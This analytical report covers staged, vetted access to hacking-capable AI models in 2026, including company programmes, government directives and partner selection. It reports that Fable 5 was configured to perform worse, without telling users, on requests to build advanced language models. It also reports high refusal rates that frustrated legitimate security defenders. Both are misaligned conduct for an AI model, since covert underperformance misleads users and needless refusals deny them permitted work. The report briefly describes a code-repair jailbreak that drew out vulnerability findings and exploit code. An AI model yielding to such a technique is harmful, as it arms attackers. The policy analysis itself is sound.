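When a company withholds a whole model, it also loses sales that have nothing to do with hacking. LLM Stats lists scores on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad problems of 97.6% for Mythos Preview, 95.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 42.3% for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's public alternative. A customer who wanted help with mathematics could buy GPT-5.4 but not Mythos Preview. Anthropic avoided most of this loss with Fable 5, which withholds only the risky answers. The lost sales help to explain why developers have rarely kept a whole flagship model from the public for long.

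Customers may also resent waiting. When OpenAI released Astra to selected Daybreak organisations on 3 September, it told other paying users that access would follow within days. Subscribers filled the replies to its announcement with complaints. According to 鲍's *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the angriest were on the expensive Pro plan, because they were used to getting new models first and now had to wait behind corporate security teams. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the "messy rollout". At first he could say only that he hoped subscribers would have Astra by the weekend.

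The Chinese article argues that repeated botched launches wear down users' trust and help competitors. But this launch did OpenAI little direct harm. Most subscribers waited only a day or two, and OpenAI compensated them with extra usage, which used computing capacity instead of cash. The complaints were largely about being behind other customers in the queue and not knowing how long the wait would be. A company could avoid some of that anger by announcing a date and keeping to it. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how much a restriction of several months would harm a developer.

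Refusals annoy the defenders these programmes are meant to help. When OpenAI launched its vetting programme in February, it admitted that safety restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". In August Axios found that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. They objected to a government order, but a company's own filters can have the same effect on defenders.

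If every model refuses a defender's requests, the defender has no better model to switch to. Once one developer offers vetted users a model that refuses less, the others risk losing those customers until they do the same. Companies therefore have a reason to copy a rival's vetted tier even if they have no interest in matching its caution. Defenders will switch, as Hugging Face did in July when it turned to a Chinese model because Anthropic's refused to help.

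Some companies would benefit from undercutting a rival's restrictions. Stratechery advised Meta in April to publish the parameters of its Muse models. Meta earned its money from advertising and did not sell models to companies, so it would lose little by giving one away, while Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to charge for theirs. In the game, Meta's score for releasing alone would be higher than 4, and a penalty that deterred OpenAI might not deter Meta. Muse was not among the most capable models at the time, so Stratechery was not advising the release of a model known to be as dangerous as Mythos Preview.

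### Competing to admit more defenders

OpenAI mostly competed with Anthropic over how many people to admit. Axios reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people, while roughly 40 organisations, by Axios's count, were getting Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Dresser's memo more bluntly described Anthropic's story as one of "fear, restriction" and control by a small elite. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a caricature and said it encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

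Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026) also described OpenAI's approach as the opposite of Anthropic's. But the comparison was too favorable to OpenAI, because most of the thousands of people it approved were getting looser safeguards on models that the public could already use. OpenAI said that permissive models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber needed "more restrictive deployments". The two companies therefore agreed that some capabilities required vetting, but disagreed about how much to release without it and how many people to approve.

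In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing into more than fifteen countries. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, about ten times as many as Glasswing had after its expansion. However, that count covers both of Daybreak's tiers, and most members may have had access only to the lower one.

The companies also tried to outdo each other in how much they offered defenders. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits in February, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in April, and OpenAI pledged $1 billion on 3 September, the day it launched Astra. That pledge pays for subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical support, mainly for organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. OpenAI wants them to use the money within six months.

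Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. Credits cost a developer less than their face value, because it only has to run the model, and new customers come to depend on its products. A water utility that reorganises its security work around Daybreak this winter will have to start paying or switch to something else when the subsidy ends. The pledge is partly a sales campaign, but it could still do a lot of good, since many of the organisations receiving credits couldn't afford the models at full price.

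Competition to admit more users could weaken restrictions even if no company openly abandons them. A developer that admits more users gets more customers, while much of the damage from a careless admission falls on strangers whose systems an intruder attacks. The incentives are the same as in the original game, with strict and lax vetting in place of restricting and releasing. So far OpenAI has tightened some of its checks as it admitted more people. From June it required stronger account security from individuals using its most permissive models, and from September it required a hardware security key for every individual Daybreak account. Those rules make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop a company from approving an unsuitable applicant because a rival would have approved them.

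### Danger as advertising

Critics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of its models to sell them. AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’* summarises sceptics' view that the company withheld Mythos Preview to create hype and attract investors. The announcement did attract attention, and the US treasury secretary called in the heads of major banks to discuss the model. Anthropic was considering selling shares to the public at the time. *Anthropic’s Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company had not substantiated its claims about the model's abilities.

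The best case for this charge works even if the danger was real. Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve Mythos Preview widely, so it would have had to ration the model anyway, and a safety warning let it present the shortage as caution. It also gave up little, since its credits for partners were worth at most $100 million, about 0.3% of the $30 billion in annualised revenue it reported that month. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Two months later it sold the public a version of Mythos with safeguards, which would be strange if the model was as dangerous as it had said.

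Anthropic had also used safety to justify a measure that hurt its competitors. When it launched Fable 5, it announced that the model would perform worse, without alerting users, when they used it to develop advanced language models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but those developers were also its rivals. After criticism, it decided to pass such requests openly to an older model instead. Stratechery sympathises with the cynics but thinks that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and it accepts that Mythos may have been dangerous enough to justify a cautious release.

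The UK AI Security Institute's tests and Mozilla's fixes to Firefox are evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger, but they don't show why the company restricted the model. OpenAI sold the comparable GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, so Anthropic's decision could have been commercial even though the danger was real.

The revenue Anthropic gave up is weaker evidence of its sincerity than it first appears. If its chips were already busy, serving Mythos Preview to more customers would have taken capacity from other products, so Anthropic gave up less revenue than demand for the model would suggest. But a chip shortage doesn't explain whom Anthropic chose. A company that only wanted to ration capacity could have raised the price or opened a waiting list. Anthropic instead selected organisations that maintain important software and gave them credits.

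Anthropic's restrictions after June are harder to explain as marketing or rationing. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were the same model at the same price, so vetting Mythos customers didn't let Anthropic charge more or save computing capacity. It only kept some abilities from people who would have paid for them. Anthropic may have acted out of self-interest, to avoid blame or to satisfy officials, but both motives depend on the abilities being dangerous.

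OpenAI's behaviour also counts against a purely commercial explanation. It had mocked Anthropic's warnings in April, boasted of its computing capacity and had millions of impatient subscribers, so it had good reason to release Astra quickly, yet it delayed the model for weeks. OpenAI has since started using warnings to sell its products too. In the September announcement of its pledge, it predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and offered defenders its products. But such warnings bring less publicity each time a company repeats them, while the risk of blame rises as models become more capable.

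## How the US government took up staged access

For nearly two years before June 2026, US officials tested some AI models before release but had no say in who could use them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave early access to a Commerce Department centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and other leading developers agreed to do the same in May, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The arrangements were voluntary and nobody had to publish the results. Within 24 days in June, the administration set out its own staged-access scheme, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to postpone a public launch.

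### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Tom's Hardware reports that he had abandoned a May draft that asked developers for 90 days of early access, and that the final version cut this to 30. The full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of testing how well models can hack, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
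2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

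The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The government gets it before they do. The order sets no date for public release, so a developer that followed every step might keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days.

The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which is where Glasswing has had most trouble. But the order provides no new money for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The order does not define a covered frontier model either. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer would be able to do little to challenge the NSA's finding, because the record would be classified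 and there is no stated standard.

One clause of the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because it applies only to that section, another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under a different law without breaching the order, and it did so ten days later.

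### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from both models unless the company obtained a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

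The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, identified the researchers as Amazon's and added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still considered the finding minor because much weaker models could do the same. The government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which has the strongest interest in playing it down.

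Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored the model to a set of US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Officials thus released the model with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if they trusted vetted organisations more than Anthropic's filters, and the scare had begun when somebody got past them. For a few days the Commerce Department was in effect running staged access, with approved defenders using Mythos 5 while the public had neither model.

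To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic says its commitments include earlier government access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for government research. The controls lasted 18 days, but these commitments apply to models that Anthropic had not yet built. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

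### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Lutnick readmitted the first Mythos partners, OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for "a small group of trusted partners". According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and officials had asked it to start with a limited release. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service.

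Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who the partners were, not that officials could choose them. But McNeal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the same arrangement. The press reports are probably right, because they are more specific than OpenAI's statement and don't contradict it.

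OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it. It didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. It called the restriction a short-term step and hoped to agree on a "repeatable process" for later models. Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The same article cites an Axios report of 8 July, 12 days into the restriction, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

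OpenAI's own risk framework would not have required it to withhold Sol, which fell short of the Critical level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI did cite uncertainty about Sol's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so it may have seen some merit in caution. But it had intended to sell the model to the public that day with safeguards, as it had done with GPT-5.5 in April. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer restricting a model because a government asked it to.

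### The unpublished framework

Both interventions preceded the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that agencies met the order's 1 August deadline for designing it, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read it were large and that officials had largely left out open-source developers. By September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

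The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to get the AI evaluation framework, Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government responded that month with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by how quickly the government replied but found that the records revealed very little. In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

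In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to the UK AI Security Institute. Its December results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the framework doesn't forbid all such sharing, though it may still limit access before release.

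GPT-6 Astra should have been the framework's first big test. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, as ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (2026) notes. The US government tested it early, but OpenAI attributed the restrictions to its own risk policy. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government's early use amounted to a review under the order, whether officials could have stopped the launch, or whether OpenAI's pause for safety work counted in its favour. Astra is therefore weaker evidence of official control than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was the more dangerous model.

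Doubts about the testers' independence also arose in November, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the Commerce Department's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were answering informally to a White House office. In June, Anthropic had cited the centre's researchers as agreeing that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Such a judgement is worth less if the researchers answer to political staff. By November the government was also helping to decide which customers got Anthropic's highest tier of access, since the company reviews every application for it with US officials.

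### Whether export law reaches a hosted model

Congress wrote export-control law mainly for goods and know-how that leave the country. The law also covers "deemed exports", in which somebody shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. A customer of Fable 5 receives only the text the model produces, not the model or its code.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for some activity. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad as Lutnick's, which covered every foreign national in the world.

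Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that requires a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

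The first ground holds only if the model is a controlled technology. The act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify one. An earlier rule on AI exports, which the administration had chosen not to enforce, covered a model's parameters but not the model offered as a service.

Even if the model counts as technology, using it from abroad may not count as exporting it. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that people who use software over the internet without receiving its code are not receiving an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

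The second ground has a narrower problem, which is that a rule about particular countries is an odd reason for a ban that also stopped a Canadian from using Fable 5 to write a web page. The danger from foreign intelligence services is still real, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the department a factual basis for worrying about it.

The government's best reply would be that letting a foreign user obtain a working exploit from an American server has much the same effect as sending the exploit abroad. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may have been concerned only with these offensive outputs, and didn't mean to claim power over AI models in general. An argument based on outputs could justify controls on some of them or on users in some countries, but it would be much harder to use it to justify a ban on all foreigners for all purposes.

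The legal case against the directive looks stronger, but a court may never rule on it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down, but Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, leaving little for a judge to undo. A future scheme that required a license to publish a model's parameters could also face a free-speech challenge. It is unclear whether parameters count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include protections for speech either way.

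### What "voluntary" means when refusal has a price

The administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing through the order without authority from a new or existing law. An article in Just Security argues that the courts would have blocked such an attempt immediately. Requests avoid this problem because they leave the courts no binding order to review, as when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol.

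Companies can still find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has other powers over them. The administration had just shown that it could take a company's best models off the market in an evening. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over its contract. A presidential memorandum in June lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Powers like these let the government penalize companies for releasing a model, and if the penalty is large enough, rival companies will all restrict their models, even if none of them believes the models are dangerous.

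Commentators on the left and right therefore call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that release needs official approval in practice although no law requires it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the June order was really an involuntary approval system from the start. The left-leaning Center for American Progress published the fullest version of the argument, by the same writer as the Lawfare analysis. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the export directive, the restriction and clearance of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to one. The president, he says, now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

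This argument fits GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI presented the model to officials, served the customers they accepted and waited for permission to sell it more widely. But the Center for American Progress goes too far when it treats the export directive as punishment for not complying with the administration's requests. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and had been working with officials on the policy for weeks. Other developers could conclude that cooperation isn't enough to protect them and that they should get explicit approval before launching.

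One forced withdrawal and one documented clearance are also weak evidence of a system. Later flagships may have gone through the same process privately, or officials may have lost interest once the immediate alarm passed. The order's supporters can't disprove the first possibility without publishing the framework, and its critics can't rule out the second.

### The case for official review and the case against it

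A developer can measure what its model does, but intelligence agencies may know things the developer doesn't, such as which groups are planning attacks, which government systems are weakest and what tools foreign hackers already have. The agencies can't share all of this with a company, so it makes sense for them to test the model themselves. Keeping the tests classified also makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them. The Congressional Research Service adds that a review window may reveal vulnerabilities and ways to abuse a model before the public gets it.

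A government can also apply one standard to competing companies, which might all accept a common rule that none would adopt alone. Anthropic made roughly this case on the day the directive arrived. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, praises the order for creating the basic structure of such a system but criticises it for making participation optional. A developer that opts out could leave a large gap in the system.

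The best arguments against the government's conduct are about how it made decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June directive arbitrary because officials acted after the release, on the strength of a jailbreak report, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. By Anthropic's account, the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models, since all their safeguards have some weaknesses. Anthropic's argument is self-interested but hard to dismiss, and officials need to decide how serious a jailbreak has to be before they act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that would measure severity by how much the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique allows, and how easily others could find and use it.

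Secrecy makes favouritism possible and hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner just before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The James Madison Institute, whose politics are very different from the Center's, also warns that a later government will inherit any choke point and use it as a political tool.

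Secrecy also does commercial harm. Tech Policy Press argues that few foreign businesses will want to depend on an American model that Washington can cut off overnight. Large developers with lawyers and security clearances can find out informally what officials want, while smaller ones have to guess. The way officials choose partners raises further fairness problems.

Most of the arguments for official review would still hold if the government published the rules. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that thresholds could be public while the tests stay classified. The administration has good reasons to hide the contents of its benchmark, but it has not explained why a developer shouldn't know when the review applies, how long it can take and how to appeal.

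### Where officials got the idea

Officials took up restricted access eight weeks after Anthropic launched Glasswing, and the launch clearly influenced them. The White House was negotiating for access to Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, so the work would have started around 21 April, two weeks after the launch. The order also resembles the industry's programmes. It uses the term "trusted partners", gives these partners early access so they can protect critical infrastructure, and is meant to get powerful models to defenders with small budgets.

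Other parts of the order have different origins. Government testing before release goes back to the 2024 agreements, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had rescinded. Neither Glasswing nor OpenAI's programme had the NSA deciding which models were dangerous. Domestic politics also played a part. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the administration felt it had to show some action as AI and cyber risks grew, but had little appetite for regulating a booming industry. Officials probably reacted to Anthropic's warning and modelled their response partly on the company's programme.

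The 12 June directive is less likely to have been modeled on Glasswing, which contains nothing like a recall. Anthropic's dispute with the administration made people suspect a different motive. Just Security noted that the department hadn't explained why it singled out Anthropic, and that some observers linked the decision to the supply-chain designation in February. The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later offers a comparison.

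| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| How they intervened | A binding export-control directive | A request |
| First users under the restriction | Nobody for two weeks, then selected US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | A small group of trusted partners |
| When officials allowed wide release | 30 June, after 18 days | 8 July, after 12 days |

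*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats OpenAI's case as the answer to whether the government had singled out Anthropic. The case shows that Anthropic wasn't the only target, but officials treated Anthropic much more harshly, and comparing the two cases can't establish why. Anthropic's models were already on sale when officials received the jailbreak report, so they couldn't ask for a smaller launch. But they could have asked Anthropic to fix the classifier before they cut off its customers. Hostility may have made officials quicker to coerce the company, even if their security concerns were sincere.

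The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol followed the precedent officials had set two weeks earlier more than it followed Glasswing. OpenAI had publicly rejected Anthropic's selective approach in April, and it limited its flagship model to chosen partners only after the government withdrew a competitor's.

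## Who is admitted and who is left out

A restricted programme mainly protects the software that its partners look after, so the choice of partners decides who gains from a head start. Anthropic picked most of the first members of Project Glasswing itself. By October, all three developers were accepting applications, while the US government had its own trusted partners but had not published how it chose them.

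### From 50 partners to thousands

In April, Anthropic wanted partners whose systems together make up a large part of what attackers could target. It invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme and chose the other members of the initial group of about 50.

Anthropic soon planned to add about 70 more organisations, according to *Eurogroup Demands Mythos Access As Anthropic AI Finds OS Zero-Days*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House opposed the plan. Four weeks later, after working with the government and others for several weeks, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners. Either officials had changed their minds or Anthropic had changed the plan enough to satisfy them.

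The new members came from more than 15 countries and worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries the first group had barely covered. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on the code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It did not publish their names, but SecurityWeek, citing the Financial Times, lists the login company Okta, Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among them.

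Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members were one in a thousand of those who needed them. But a partner such as Microsoft protects far more computers than its own, so the number of members understates the programme's reach.

In October Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list with an application process. All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and Glasswing's members move to the highest tier.

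| Who chooses | Whom the programme is for | How to join | Latest published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security teams that qualify, and individuals in the lowest tier | Online application | About 200 organisations in June, before the new tiers |
| OpenAI | Verified defenders, with subsidies for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others | Application with identity checks | 2,000 organisations and workspaces in September |
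| Google | "High-priority" defenders such as governments, hospitals and telecoms companies | Through a Google Cloud account team | At least 650 partners |
| US government | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In June, Glasswing selected partners mostly by how many people would suffer if their software failed. The October programme puts more weight on whether applicants can prove who they are and what they do. A small water utility might do well under the June criterion because a whole town depends on it, but badly under the October one because it has no security team to vouch for.

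### The government's list

Under the June executive order, officials help developers choose the trusted partners that get a powerful model early. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies don't know how to get it. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework called for high-security storage and detailed logs of who used the models. It was unclear which partners would qualify and whether any foreign government could. The White House showed the details only to participating companies, so US allies were uncertain too, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

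Officials may also control the developers' own partner lists. In July, CNBC reported that future Glasswing and Daybreak partners would need explicit government approval, citing two people familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) also reports a White House official's denial. The official said that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

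Later events partly support CNBC's sources. In August Anthropic wrote that it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, and it now works with officials to review applications for its highest tier. But officials are unlikely to have examined each of OpenAI's 2,000 approvals. They probably concentrated on access to the most capable models and left the developers to vet other applicants.

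Wilson Sonsini warns companies that officials may ask trusted partners on the government's list to disclose sensitive information and commit to continuing cooperation. A volunteer project without a large bank's lawyers who specialize in government work probably can't judge whether to accept those terms.

### Three kinds of defender

The 2025 policy paper that described differential access also suggested whom to admit first. It rated defenders on how much depends on them and how well they could use and protect a powerful model.

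**Keystone defenders** rate highly on both. They include makers of operating systems, large cloud providers and major security firms, and one fix from them may protect millions of customers.

**Low-maturity critical actors** run essential services but have weak security or little expertise. An electricity company may depend on decades-old control equipment, and strict safety rules may make it slow to install anything new. The researchers recommend helping such companies partly through the equipment makers and security firms that serve them.

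**Force multipliers**, such as independent researchers, universities and bug bounty hunters, are less critical themselves but can find flaws in many other people's systems. They adopt new tools quickly, but they are numerous and hard to supervise, so they would be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became much more dangerous.

Anthropic's April list closely matches the first group. Ten months earlier, the researchers had named seven of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners as examples of keystone defenders: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Linux (the partner was the Linux Foundation), though anyone ranking defenders by importance would have picked many of the same names.

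Critical organisations with weak security gained access later. Anthropic added power and water companies in June. In October it began sending engineers to work on site with operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, while admitting that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's billion dollars of credits are also largely for this group. Model access alone wouldn't do much for a utility with nobody to run the model, so the engineers may help it more than the credits do.

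Individual researchers, who are force multipliers, have been able to apply to OpenAI since February, but Anthropic still confines them to its lowest tier.

Volunteer software maintainers don't fit well into any of the groups. Their code can be as critical as Apple's, and they know it better than anyone, but they may have no company, no security certificate and no free time. An AI developer that requires formal evidence of good security would turn many of them away.

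### A flaw in a shared library

Suppose two volunteers maintain an open-source library for unpacking compressed files, which other programs build into their own code. A large phone company uses it in every phone, and thousands of smaller products, including hospital software and home routers, use it too. The dates below are invented, but the attacker's speed comes from the estimates in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

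First, suppose that only the phone company has the restricted model:

1. The model finds a flaw in the library. The company corrects its own copy, which the open licence allows, and updates its phones in week 2.
2. It reports the flaw to the volunteers. They have a long queue of other reports, and they release a corrected library in week 12.
3. An attacker compares the phone software before and after the update. With Opus 4.6, working back from a patch to an exploit takes about six weeks (1/0.17), so the attack is ready around week 8.

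The company's fix has protected its own customers, but it has also shown the attacker where to find the flaw. For at least four weeks, the attacker can break into the smaller products, and their makers have no official patch to install.

Now suppose the volunteers also have the model. They use it to reproduce the flaw, check the rest of the library for the same mistake, and write and test a patch. They finish in week 4, and the phone company delays its update so that the patch and the update come out on the same day.

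| | Only the phone company has access | The volunteers have access too |
|---|---|---|
| Phones get the fix | Week 2 | Week 4 |
| Other products can get the fix | Week 12 | Week 4 |
| Attacker has an exploit | About week 8 | About week 10 |
| Other products are exposed | From week 8 until they update | Only if they take more than six weeks to update |
| Products that nobody updates | Exposed from week 8 | Exposed from week 10 |

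Phone users wait two weeks longer in the second case, which matters if an attacker already knows about the flaw. Everyone else is much better off, except owners of old routers that never get updates.

The benefit depends on the model saving the volunteers eight weeks, and it might not. Glasswing's backlog suggests that many maintainers need time more than they need help finding flaws. The phone company could achieve much the same result by writing a good patch for the library and giving it to the volunteers before updating its own phones. In its launch terms, Glasswing asked partners only to share information with one another as far as they could.

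OpenAI's Patch the Planet project combines its models with human help. The security firm Trail of Bits checks what the models find and helps develop patches, and maintainers decide which to accept. OpenAI reports 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 458 accepted patches, or about one patch for every four findings. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to maintainers. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the flaws and projects differ, but OpenAI's higher rate is what we would expect if the main shortage is expert labour.

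### Advantages over competitors

Mythos Preview was a much better general model than anything else Anthropic sold in April. A partner that used it for ordinary programming or analysis would have had an advantage over a competitor that couldn't buy it. Developers limit partners to security work, but that work overlaps with ordinary business. By June Anthropic was recommending Mythos Preview for checking software before release and for rebuilding old programs in safer languages, work that software companies would otherwise pay engineers to do.

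This general advantage did not last long. Partners got Mythos Preview several weeks before the April announcement, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after it.

For companies that sell security, the advantage can last longer. An analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen, an early member, used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in twelve days, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Booz Allen says this would normally take a larger team several months. The company sells security services, and its estimate appears in an article promoting the model. If the estimate is even roughly right, Booz Allen could bid far less for such work than a consultancy without access.

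Among product makers, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had the model from the start, and from August Anthropic worked with its partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. Other vendors could register their interest. A small vendor with a good product may lose customers because a larger one can advertise the stronger model. This harms security as well as competition if the small vendor's customers include the hospitals and utilities that most need help.

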